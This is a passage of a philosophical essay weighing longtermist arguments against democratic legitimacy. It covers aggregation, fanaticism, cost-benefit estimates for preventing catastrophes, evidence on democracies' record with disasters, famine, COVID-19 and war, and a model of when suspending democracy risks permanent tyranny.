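Another reply is that an equal say has strict priority over other goods, so no amount of them can make up for losing it. This leads to absurd results when people are uncertain. Suppose a new ambulance service would save a thousand lives a year but raise the chance that somebody can't reach a polling station by one in a billion. Strict priority would require the government to reject the service. And since extinction would permanently end everyone's say, strict priority could even favour closing the laboratories.

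A more plausible version gives priority to individuals with serious claims. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* uses a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many viewers are watching.

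Mogensen thinks we should rescue Jones even though, with enough viewers, leaving him where he is would have the better outcome. Relieving many people of slightly milder pain is better than relieving one person of severe pain, and relieving even more people of still milder pain is better than that. Enough steps of this kind lead to the annoyance of missing a football match, so sparing enough viewers that annoyance is better than relieving Jones's pain. If we should still rescue him, even an enormous amount of value doesn't settle what we ought to do.

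Mogensen says Greaves and MacAskill accept that a typical longtermist project offers each of a vast number of possible people only a tiny chance of a large benefit. If a tiny chance of a large benefit counts as a trivial benefit, the serious claims of living people may take priority over the claims of these possible people. Karri Heikkinen also finds a conflict between strong longtermism and views that limit how far small claims add up, and advises longtermists to argue against such views rather than try to accommodate them.

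In the invented case, this reply would require us to keep the laboratories open, even though closing them would save an expected four million lives. Closing them would give each living person one chance in 2,000 of escaping death. A patient who will probably die without the new treatments has a far stronger individual claim than that, so her claim would prevail if we compared claims one person at a time. Chappell raises a different difficulty in the discussion below his essay. He finds it hard to see how anyone could have a duty to do something while also having reason to hope that they fail.

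### Tiny probabilities of vast value

The argument from scale can also commit people to pursuing very unlikely rewards. In Schmidt and Barrett's example, someone can save a hundred lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves a thousand lives on average, so it has the higher expected value, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for preferring such gambles no matter how small the chance of success.

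In politics, fanaticism would let anyone with an ambitious story about the far future claim a justification for taking power. The leaders of a coup could say it had a one-in-a-billion chance of securing 10⁴⁵ lives, and nobody could show that the chance was only one in a trillion. Even if somebody could, the expected gain would still be 10³³ lives.

Ignoring probabilities below some level, such as one in a million, could solve this problem but would create others. A government that reviewed risks separately could approve 1,000 laboratories that each added one chance in two million of extinction. Together they would add one chance in 2,000, as much as the closures would remove. A cut-off also causes trouble for single choices. Suppose someone will always accept a 1% smaller chance of success in return for saving ten times as many lives. After about 1,400 of these trades, the chance of success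 is below one in a million. Anyone who refuses the final gamble has to say which trade was a mistake, even though each one looks good.

In any case, this reply doesn't help the voters who want to keep the laboratories open, because one in 2,000 isn't a tiny probability. People insure themselves against less likely events. Schmidt and Barrett think institutions can often avoid the problem because a government is much more likely to make a difference than an individual donor.

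### Justifying power to the people subject to it

The officials would also have to justify their actions to the patients. An appeal to a hundred trillion possible people would fail an acceptability requirement like Estlund's, because a patient could reasonably deny that people lose anything by never existing. Schmidt and Barrett add that many theorists think a state can lose legitimacy by behaving very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good.

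This rules out only some reasons for closing the laboratories. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that efforts to prevent extinction might be justifiable to everyone because they protect people living now, and the patient can hardly deny that she has a reason to want to stay alive. But she may still think that one chance in 2,000 is too small to make up for losing her treatment.

The drawback of requiring everyone's acceptance is that it favours government inaction. The patient's neighbour, who wanted the laboratories closed, never accepted the danger he now lives with. But they will stay open if closing them requires a justification that both he and the patient accept, while leaving them open requires none.

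### What cost-benefit analysis already supports

A justification that living people could accept may be easier to find than the argument from scale suggests. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. These imply about a 17% chance of at least one global catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% in a decade. Each American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

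Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
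3. Government agencies estimate the value of saving a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

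The weakest part of the case is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a very large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 of them. If the true figure were one in 2,000, the benefit would be $323 billion on their cautious figures, which might not cover the package's cost. They acknowledge that machine learning researchers' answers in one survey were implausibly sensitive to small changes in question wording. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it can rely on past events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Reducing the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year.

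The same method applies to the referendum. At $11.8 million a life, removing one chance in 2,000 of dying is worth $5,900 to each person. If the closures would cost each citizen less than that, the voters rejected a reduction in risk that they would probably have paid for in a safer car. But a preference that economists infer from wages and purchases isn't a vote, and voters may have reasons that their spending doesn't reveal.

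Shulman and Thornley would not let governments go far beyond what the present generation is willing to pay. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They call this policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. That is mainly a prediction about voters, though they also think there are clear moral objections to imposing such policies. The closures may also be democratically unacceptable by this definition, even if they pass a cost-benefit test.

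Citizens may also be willing to pay for things that don't benefit them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start to rebuild civilisation. Longtermists can try to persuade people to give more. In one survey Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

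Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to this limit. They argue that it would do little harm to the future, because the best measures also protect living people and each measure reduces the amount of risk the others can remove. Suppose safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak destroys humanity. Either would reduce a 1% risk to 0.5%, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25 percentage points. This argument won't persuade someone who accepts the argument from scale. If *F* is a million times *V*, a further reduction of one in 100,000 is still worth ten times as much as abiding by the vote. Their argument about trust is better. If citizens think longtermists would impose heavy burdens on them, they will keep longtermists out of power, and future people will lose even the measures that would have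 benefited everyone.

### Whether future people belong to the public

Under Shulman and Thornley's proposal, living people decide how much to spend on future people. A critic could compare this with a country where only men vote, each with an equal say, on how much to spend on women. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should influence it or be represented in it. If that is right, a referendum that ignores future people is itself undemocratic, and officials who override it could claim to be correcting it. Schmidt and Barrett ask how compelling an ideal of democracy can be if it disenfranchises most people.

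However, if a hundred trillion future people had an equal say with the eight billion people alive today, the living would have about one vote in 12,500, and whoever cast the votes of future people would decide every outcome.

It is also unclear whom a decision affects. Closing the laboratories would change when people meet and have children, so after a few generations different people would exist than if the laboratories had stayed open. Someone who owes his existence to the decision can't easily complain that it made him worse off. If the laboratories kill everybody, there will be no future people whom the referendum excluded. Defenders of the principle can extend it to everyone a decision might affect, but then almost everyone has a claim to a say in almost everything.

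Even if future people belong to the public, they can't choose a representative, tell her what they want or dismiss her. Children can't do these things either, but they grow up and can confront the adults who spoke for them, whereas the people of the year 3000 will never meet anyone who represents them today. One guardian of future people might want to close the laboratories to protect them, while another might want to keep the laboratories open because future people will need the medicines. Living people would have to choose between the guardians, which would return the decision to the electorate that the guardians were meant to correct.

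### Institutions that voters cannot change

Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutions designed around the far future would have to be free of this control. They list five requirements: permanence, irreversible decisions, authority based on expertise, protection from popular pressure, and priority for future people when interests conflict. They then consider what would happen to four features of democracy.

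| Feature of democracy | What would replace it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials regularly need a new mandate | Permanent bodies | A council for future generations whose members serve for life |
| Later majorities can reverse decisions | Entrenched decisions | A rule that only a 90% majority can change AI safety protocols |
| Officials answer to the people they govern | Officials who claim to answer to future people | A board that can override present majorities |
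| Each generation can choose a new direction | A direction fixed by experts | Values locked into a powerful AI |

Gregory and Maheshwari compare this to replacing the engine, wheels, transmission, steering and frame of a car. The country might still hold elections, but they think it would no longer be a democracy. They leave open whether humanity's survival could justify the change, and object mainly to the claim that a country could remain democratic after it.

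The 90% rule illustrates the danger. If 89% of voters in 2075 thought a safety protocol had become harmful, the other 11% could keep it in force.

Gregory and Maheshwari are less convincing when they say that all five requirements follow from giving the long-term future any significant weight. A commenter on their essay objects that a pure longtermist might want these features, but not every longtermist institution must have them. A policy that a simple majority can repeal may still do a lot of good, and a country could devote 10% of its public spending to the long term while allocating the rest as usual. The commenter adds that longtermists have their own reason to leave important decisions to future people, who will probably know more.

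These objections seem right. Congress could fund Shulman and Thornley's package through ordinary legislation, and a later Congress could cancel it. Gregory and Maheshwari acknowledge that the United States already has permanent institutions such as the Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve. They worry that enough such institutions would make democratic choice impossible, which is a much weaker objection to a single safety board for laboratories.

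## Do democracies handle catastrophic risks worse than other governments?

Congress could fund Shulman and Thornley's package, but Porter and Gibbons would expect voter ignorance and short-termism to make that harder. Other kinds of government might do no better.

Nobody can directly compare how well different governments prevent extinction, and humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence. Suppose the world would face a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year under democracy and half that under some other system. The chance of surviving a century would be about 90% under democracy and 95% under the alternative, so people who made it through the century would have learned almost nothing about which system was safer.

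Researchers therefore study smaller disasters, which are better evidence about some existential risks than others. A government's success against ordinary epidemics is some evidence that it would handle engineered ones well, but much weaker evidence that it could handle an AI system with the wrong goals, because no government has dealt with anything similar. Success against smaller disasters is also weak evidence when governments prepare because they fear voters will punish them afterwards, since extinction would leave no voters.

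### How Americans vote after disasters

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. They combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for national swings in the vote, so permanent differences between places such as Florida and Ohio could not produce the result.

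When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect. The estimate is precise enough to suggest that the same increase in preparedness spending would probably have gained the party no more than about 0.12 points, although few counties ever received that much. The government spent far more on what voters rewarded, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

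Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, though sampling error alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund. If it chose the most urgent ones, further spending would prevent less damage per dollar. But even a return of $3 would suggest that neglecting preparedness is a mistake.

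Healy and Malhotra doubt that voters' short-sightedness explains their results. Voters rewarded the president only for relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops. They did not reward him for relief spent on clearing debris and other shared needs, even though it also arrived soon after the disaster. People seem to have rewarded him for money they received themselves.

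This fits poorly with selectorate theory, which predicts that leaders who need millions of votes will provide public goods because that is the cheapest way to win them. It also suggests that democracies may do poorly at reducing existential risk, because a lower chance of extinction is about as widely shared as a benefit can be.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that election results don't reveal what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked whether the government should prioritise disaster prevention or relief. Prevention won by 69% to 20%, with majorities even among Republicans and people who distrusted the government. They also asked respondents about governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention raised respondents' willingness to re-elect a governor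 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. In a 2023 survey of 2,104 people, respondents still put prevention first, although support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points.

Before any survey question mentioned prevention, 30% of respondents brought it up themselves when asked about disaster spending, and 33% brought up relief. This suggests that people weren't supporting prevention only because it sounds responsible. Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects, but if one more had failed, the approval rate for prevention would have been slightly below average. Politicians may also have called these votes just after a disaster, when they expected to win.

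Both studies could be right if voters want prevention but rarely notice when they get it. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had done, while most real voters never hear when a levee is strengthened. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which voters wanted more spending on both preparedness and relief, while legislators were more willing to spend on relief.

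If the problem is mainly ignorance of what policies achieve, information should help. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave preparedness 48%. They also randomly varied what they told people about the effectiveness and cost of preparing. Both kinds of information changed support for preparedness, about equally among Democrats and Republicans. Experience of a disaster made no consistent difference, but patient people were more willing to invest in preparedness. So impatience matters, even if it isn't the main reason for Healy and Malhotra's result.

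Voters' reactions to later policies have been mixed. California stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* finds that this had no overall effect on support for incumbents, but that voters rewarded them modestly where insurers had caused little disruption beforehand. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, report more encouraging results for a Mexico City programme that helped households withstand water shortages. Because that programme helped particular households, its success with voters would be consistent with Healy and Malhotra's finding about direct payments.

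Short, who co-wrote the survey, thinks voters are unlikely to punish spending on prevention if it isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the suffering it would avoid (Georgia Tech, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, 2026). The officials in the invented case could meet those conditions and still lose, because closing the laboratories would take treatments away from people who are already ill. The surveys asked about taxes and cuts to unnamed programmes, which are much easier to accept than losing treatment.

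None of these studies shows that a dictator would have built more levees.

### Famines

Sen does compare political systems when he observes that democracies with a free press don't have substantial famines. His best-known comparison is between India and China. Tens of millions of people died in China's famine of 1958 to 1961, while local officials reported excellent harvests to superiors who punished bad news. Independent India had no famine on that scale. Wealth can't explain the difference, since both countries were very poor.

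The rule has possible exceptions. People died in food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these crises count against Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine substantial. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2009), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, used selectorate theory to explain why democracies might sometimes fail to prevent famine deaths. If a famine affects only a small minority, a government that needs a majority may lose little support by doing nothing. They expected democracies to have fewer famine deaths than autocracies, but still some.

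A free press, rather than the vote, may be what protects people. Healy and Malhotra cite Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess's finding that Indian politicians responded more actively to crises when the media had a greater presence. A liberal epistocracy with a free press might therefore prevent famines too, although its leaders would have less reason to fear bad publicity among people who couldn't vote.

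Jean Drèze and Sen also noted in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India had done much worse than China on ordinary malnutrition and disease. They estimated that India's higher death rate led to more extra deaths about every eight years than China's famine had caused in total. Elections and newspapers seem to work well against sudden disasters with visible victims, but much less well against dangers that never become news. A small annual chance of extinction is closer to a danger that never becomes news.

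### COVID-19 deaths

During the pandemic, several studies found that democracies had more COVID-19 deaths than autocracies. According to *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, the usual explanation is that respect for individual rights prevented democracies from taking drastic measures. But these studies relied on the death counts that governments chose to report. Belarus reported few deaths, although its president, Alexander Lukashenko, had dismissed the danger and been slow to act.

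*Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?* calls the evidence for an autocratic advantage weak. The link between democracy and reported deaths disappears when researchers control for either how open governments are with data or a range of other political and institutional differences. This doesn't prove that autocracies lied, because those other differences might have affected deaths directly.

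Some researchers have used Benford's law to look for signs of invented COVID-19 figures. According to the law, in many naturally occurring sets of numbers that span a wide range, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern, and autocracies' figures were more likely than democracies' to deviate from it. But deaths follow the pattern only while they are growing roughly exponentially, so a strict lockdown that worked could also make accurate figures look suspicious.

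A better measure is excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected. It includes people who were never tested and is harder to manipulate. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* recommends it for comparing countries. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths. Jain, Clarke and Beaney (2022), in *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 78 countries and found lower excess mortality in the more democratic ones. But many countries don't register deaths reliably, and these are often poor and undemocratic, so excluding them could bias the comparison.

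The end date of the comparison also matters. China kept COVID deaths very low for almost three years, then abandoned its restrictions in December 2022 with little preparation. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the next two months. They had to work from university obituaries and internet searches, and their range was 0.7 to 4.4 million. A study that stopped in November 2022 would make China's government look far more successful than one that stopped in February 2023.

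Democracies also differed greatly from one another. New Zealand and Taiwan did very well in the first two years, while the United States and Peru did badly. Social trust may explain some of this. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a *Lancet* study of 177 countries, estimated that the world would have had about 40% fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted others at least as much as Danes do, and about 13% fewer if they had trusted their governments at least as much as Danes do. Both estimates assume that the relationship between trust and infections is causal. Neither kind of trust is the same as democracy, and a government that overrode referendums might well reduce both.

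Porter and Gibbons use the pandemic as an example of democracy's failings, but they concede that most existing non-democracies would also have been terribly underprepared for a much deadlier virus. On the evidence so far, neither system seems to have a clear advantage.

### Climate change

Climate change resembles existential risk in one respect, because today's voters must make sacrifices for benefits that go largely to foreigners and future people. Democracies seem better at making promises about it than at keeping them. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer studied 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that democracies made stronger political commitments, such as joining climate treaties, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous.

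A simple comparison of national emissions totals could make democracy look worse or better than it is, because most established democracies are rich. Rich countries burn more fuel, but they can also cut the emissions on their own territory by importing steel instead of making it, which does nothing for the climate.

Corruption matters too. *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (Povitkina 2018) examined 144 countries between 1970 and 2011. More democratic countries had lower carbon dioxide emissions where corruption was low, but democracy made no apparent difference where corruption was high. One plausible reason is that a government elected to cut pollution will fail if factories can bribe the inspectors. The findings give corrupt democracies a reason to clean up their administrations, but there is little reason to expect a corrupt autocracy to do better.

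Wurster's doubts about democracies' record beyond easy, local problems give us reason not to assume that success in cleaning up rivers will carry over to preventing extinction. But these doubts fall far short of showing that autocracies do better on the hard problems.

### War

The most impressive part of democracy's record may be that established democracies have almost never fought one another, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. This matters for existential risk because a war between great powers could become nuclear, and because hostile governments find it harder to cooperate on other dangers.

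The usual explanations for peace between democracies are that voters bear the burdens of war and that democratic governments find each other's promises easier to believe. But democracies also tend to be rich, trade heavily with one another and belong to the same alliances. Porter and Gibbons cite scholars who attribute much of this peace to liberal institutions, including trade. If they are right, a liberal country without equal votes might be just as peaceful.

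Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) concluded in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* that a hidden factor could explain away the correlation between democracy and peace only if it were 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs of countries. An entirely accidental correlation is therefore very unlikely, but the result doesn't show whether voting or something that usually comes with it keeps the peace.

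The democratic peace gives limited protection today, however, because it applies only between democracies. The United States faces two autocracies, Russia and China, and democracies have fought many wars against autocracies. Making one side more democratic would not necessarily make those relationships safer.

### Systems without a record

Porter and Gibbons could accept nearly all of this, since democracies could do better than autocracies like China and Belarus without doing better than a liberal epistocracy. But the record of autocracies also gives no reason to expect a liberal epistocracy to succeed. Liberal epistocracy is untried and might do worse than democracy, so the mere possibility that it would do better is a weak reason to prefer it.

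Liberal democracies contain some expert institutions that voters don't control directly, and these provide a little evidence about how an epistocracy might perform. In early 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a highly respected scientific agency, distributed faulty COVID-19 tests, and federal rules delayed many other laboratories from using their own. Voter ignorance had very little to do with these failures. Other expert bodies performed much better, including those that assessed vaccines, but an epistocracy would still have to solve the ordinary problems of bureaucracies.

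### Whether the public is the reckless party

Critics of democracy usually imagine voters who accept a danger that experts want to reduce, as in the referendum on the laboratories, and real voters sometimes do. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war in which invading Iran would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. Roughly 60% approved of instead launching a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill two million civilians. The respondents were not making a real decision about nuclear war, but it would be rash to assume that voters are always cautious.

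Americans appear much more cautious about AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development, while 9% said it should develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. This is fairly good evidence because the question mentioned a downside of keeping the rules.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The wording makes caution an easy choice, since few people will say they want a machine nobody can control, and respondents didn't have to say which medicines or jobs they would give up.

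Support for regulation extends beyond the United States. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. But "regulation" can mean anything from labelling advertisements to closing laboratories, so this agreement might disappear once a parliament proposed a specific law.

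In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI also told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. In May 2025 he warned senators against requiring government approval before release. Leaders' positions can change quickly with politics and competition, but in 2025 the American public was clearly more willing than Altman to make companies wait.

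Experts outside these companies are harder to classify. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Half of the adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the experts. Yet majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Anyone who wants to minimise existential risk, as Porter and Gibbons do, has to count public caution about AI in democracy's favour, even if voters know very little about AI. A critic of democracy may object that some voters are cautious for bad reasons, because they are thinking of films or of losing their jobs. Their caution could also be a serious mistake if superintelligence could safely cure most diseases.

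The larger doubt is whether this caution will affect elections. Voters can tell a pollster they want strict rules and then choose a candidate because of rent or immigration. The disaster studies suggest that even if four in five Americans want safer AI, a politician who delivers it might gain no more from it than presidents gained from flood control.

### Voting and deliberation about the future

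Experiments can test whether voting makes people more or less willing to sacrifice for those who come later. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Oliver Hauser and colleagues gave groups of five a shared pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool was refilled for the next group. Otherwise, later groups got nothing. The players never met their successors and had no selfish reason to leave them anything.

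When people decided individually, the groups almost always destroyed the pool, because a minority took too much even though most players took a sustainable amount. When the players voted and everyone received the median amount proposed, the groups consistently preserved the pool, but voting failed when it did not bind everyone. Binding votes worked because the generous majority could restrain the greedy minority, and because people willing to cooperate no longer feared that others would make their sacrifice pointless.

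This result is encouraging for democracy, but it compares voting with having no government, and a generous dictator could also have saved the pool. If two-thirds of people would take a sustainable amount, a ruler chosen at random would save the pool about 67% of the time. A vote among five people would save it about 79% of the time, and larger electorates would do better still. If only a third of people were willing to make the sacrifice, the random ruler would save the pool more often than the vote. The advantage of voting depends on most people caring enough about the future, as they seemed to when only a little money was at stake.

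Discussion can change how much people care about future generations. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017), in *Negotiating with the future*, had groups of three choose between more money for themselves and a sustainable option that left the next group better off. Without special instructions, 28% of the groups chose the sustainable option. When one member was assigned to speak for the next group, 60% did. This supports proposals for representatives of future people and suggests that such representatives could have some influence without a veto. But the participants were playing for small sums, and 40% of the groups with a representative still chose the money.

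Neither experiment tested whether people can judge a difficult risk. The players knew exactly what would destroy the pool, whereas the voters in the referendum had to decide whether to believe a scientific estimate. A citizens' assembly might help voters by letting them question the advisers and hear from someone speaking for future people. There is still very little evidence that this would work for an unfamiliar extinction risk.

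### Which claims about short-termism the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that elected politicians can have weak incentives to prevent disasters, even when prevention is excellent value. The evidence comes mainly from American spending on natural disasters, but there is no obvious reason to expect politicians to have stronger incentives to prevent less visible dangers. Voters often say they want more prevention and vote for it when it is on the ballot, but they often fail to reward politicians who provide it without much publicity. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that voters generally oppose prevention or don't care about the future.

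Reformers could respond by making prevention more visible. Nothing here shows that taking away people's votes would help. Existing autocracies have no clear advantage on epidemics or climate change and have a worse record on famine. A liberal system without equal votes might do better than any of them, but the case for it has to rest on theory.

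## Can exceptional power be trusted when mistakes cannot be undone?

A government that sees no good case for replacing democracy might still want to suspend it for a few years to deal with one particular danger. This seems easier to justify when the danger could kill everyone, because no later election could correct a failure to prevent it. A leader who doesn't have to wait for a majority may be able to act sooner and more thoroughly.

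But the leader may refuse to give up the power, and by then nobody may be able to take it back. Permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, so suspending democracy to reduce the risk of a different catastrophe makes this one more likely.

### A model of suspension

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction if it stays democratic and a 7% chance if it suspends democracy until the danger has passed. Let *F* be the value of the future if humanity survives and avoids tyranny. Let *t* be the probability that the suspension becomes a permanent tyranny, given that humanity survives, and suppose that a tyranny keeps 20% of the future's value. The expected values are then:

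- staying democratic: 0.90 × *F*
- suspending democracy: 0.93 × [(1 − *t*) × *F* + *t* × 0.2 × *F*] = 0.93 × (1 − 0.8*t*) × *F*

Suspending democracy is worse when 0.93 × (1 − 0.8*t*) is below 0.90, where *t* is the chance that the emergency rulers stay for ever. Once *t* exceeds about 4%, that risk outweighs the benefit of cutting extinction risk by nearly a third.

*F* appears on both sides and cancels out, so the comparison is the same whether the future holds a hundred trillion people or 10⁴⁵. A larger future makes tyranny and extinction worse in the same proportion. But if *V*, the worth of abiding by a vote, is a fixed amount, a large enough future can still outweigh it. The size of the future is then a reason to worry less about wronging the voters, but not about tyranny.

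More generally, let *p* be the extinction risk under democracy, *q* the risk under suspension, and *k* the share of the future's value that a tyranny keeps. The highest acceptable value of *t* is

(*p* − *q*) / [(1 − *q*) × (1 − *k*)].

| Case | *p* | *q* | *k* | Highest acceptable *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% | 7% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Suspension helps less | 10% | 9% | 20% | 1.4% |
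| Suspension removes most of the danger | 10% | 1% | 20% | 11.4% |
| The danger is much greater | 50% | 35% | 20% | 28.8% |
| Tyranny makes the future worthless | 10% | 7% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Tyranny is fairly mild | 10% | 7% | 80% | 16.1% |
| The laboratories | 0.1% | 0.05% | 20% | 0.06% |

The answer depends heavily on how much the suspension helps, and less on exactly how bad the tyranny would be, unless the tyranny would be mild. If officials think suspension has only an even chance of helping at all, they should use the average risk of 8.5% for *q*, which lowers the limit to about 2%.

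For the laboratories, the limit on the chance of permanent tyranny is about one in 1,600. A single order closing some laboratories probably carries a smaller chance than that, but a general practice of overriding votes could exceed the limit. In the earlier example of 1,000 supposed emergencies, officials overrode the vote 235 times. If each override had a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in permanent tyranny, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 21%.

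The model gives no weight to a dictatorship that lasts fifty years and then falls, although it would ruin many lives. It also leaves out the chance that democracy collapses into tyranny without being suspended, so only the chance of tyranny that suspension adds should count against it. And in the model, the choice is now or never. If a danger is growing slowly, a government can keep its democracy this year and still suspend it later, but it may never be able to end a suspension. That is a reason to wait, though a catastrophe might happen in the meantime.

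### What governments have done with emergency powers

Governments have used exceptional powers often enough to provide some evidence about *t*. About 90% of constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency* (2024). These provisions let governments react faster and with fewer restrictions, which also makes them easy to misuse.

Some governments have given exceptional powers back. Jonathan Sumption, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in an interview with IAI, a British philosophy magazine, that Britain turned itself into a temporary dictatorship during the Second World War. He thinks the extreme circumstances of the war and the temporary nature of the measures were mostly enough of a safeguard. Parliament repeatedly postponed the general election, but Britain held one in July 1945, before the war with Japan had ended, and voters removed Winston Churchill.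 Some of the powers outlasted the war, however, and Britons had to carry identity cards until 1952.

Other governments kept emergency powers much longer. In February 1933, after a fire at the German parliament, the president issued a decree suspending civil liberties "until further notice", and it stayed in force until 1945. Egypt's government maintained a state of emergency almost continuously from 1981 to 2012.

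In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, so the estimate is sensitive to how they analysed the data. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* explains that the 59% figure accounts for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. But a leader who already plans to dismantle democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and can also make the patient worse.

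Even if the whole effect is causal, *t* need not be large. Suppose that without an emergency, a democracy has a 4% chance of starting to erode. A 75% increase would bring this to 7%. If all the additional erosion ended in dictatorship, and one dictatorship in ten became permanent, the emergency would add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny. That is far below the 4% limit, though well above the limit for the laboratories.

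Some evidence also suggests that democracies are sturdy. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that from 1920 to 2019, democracies that started to backslide survived more often than they broke down, helped by wealth and party competition. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman estimates that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely low, and far lower than it was in any democracy that has failed.

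This evidence supports a low *t* for a limited emergency in a rich democracy, but it is less informative about suspending democracy altogether. Most states of emergency leave opposition parties in parliament and an election scheduled. A full suspension would stop the competition that helped past democracies recover.

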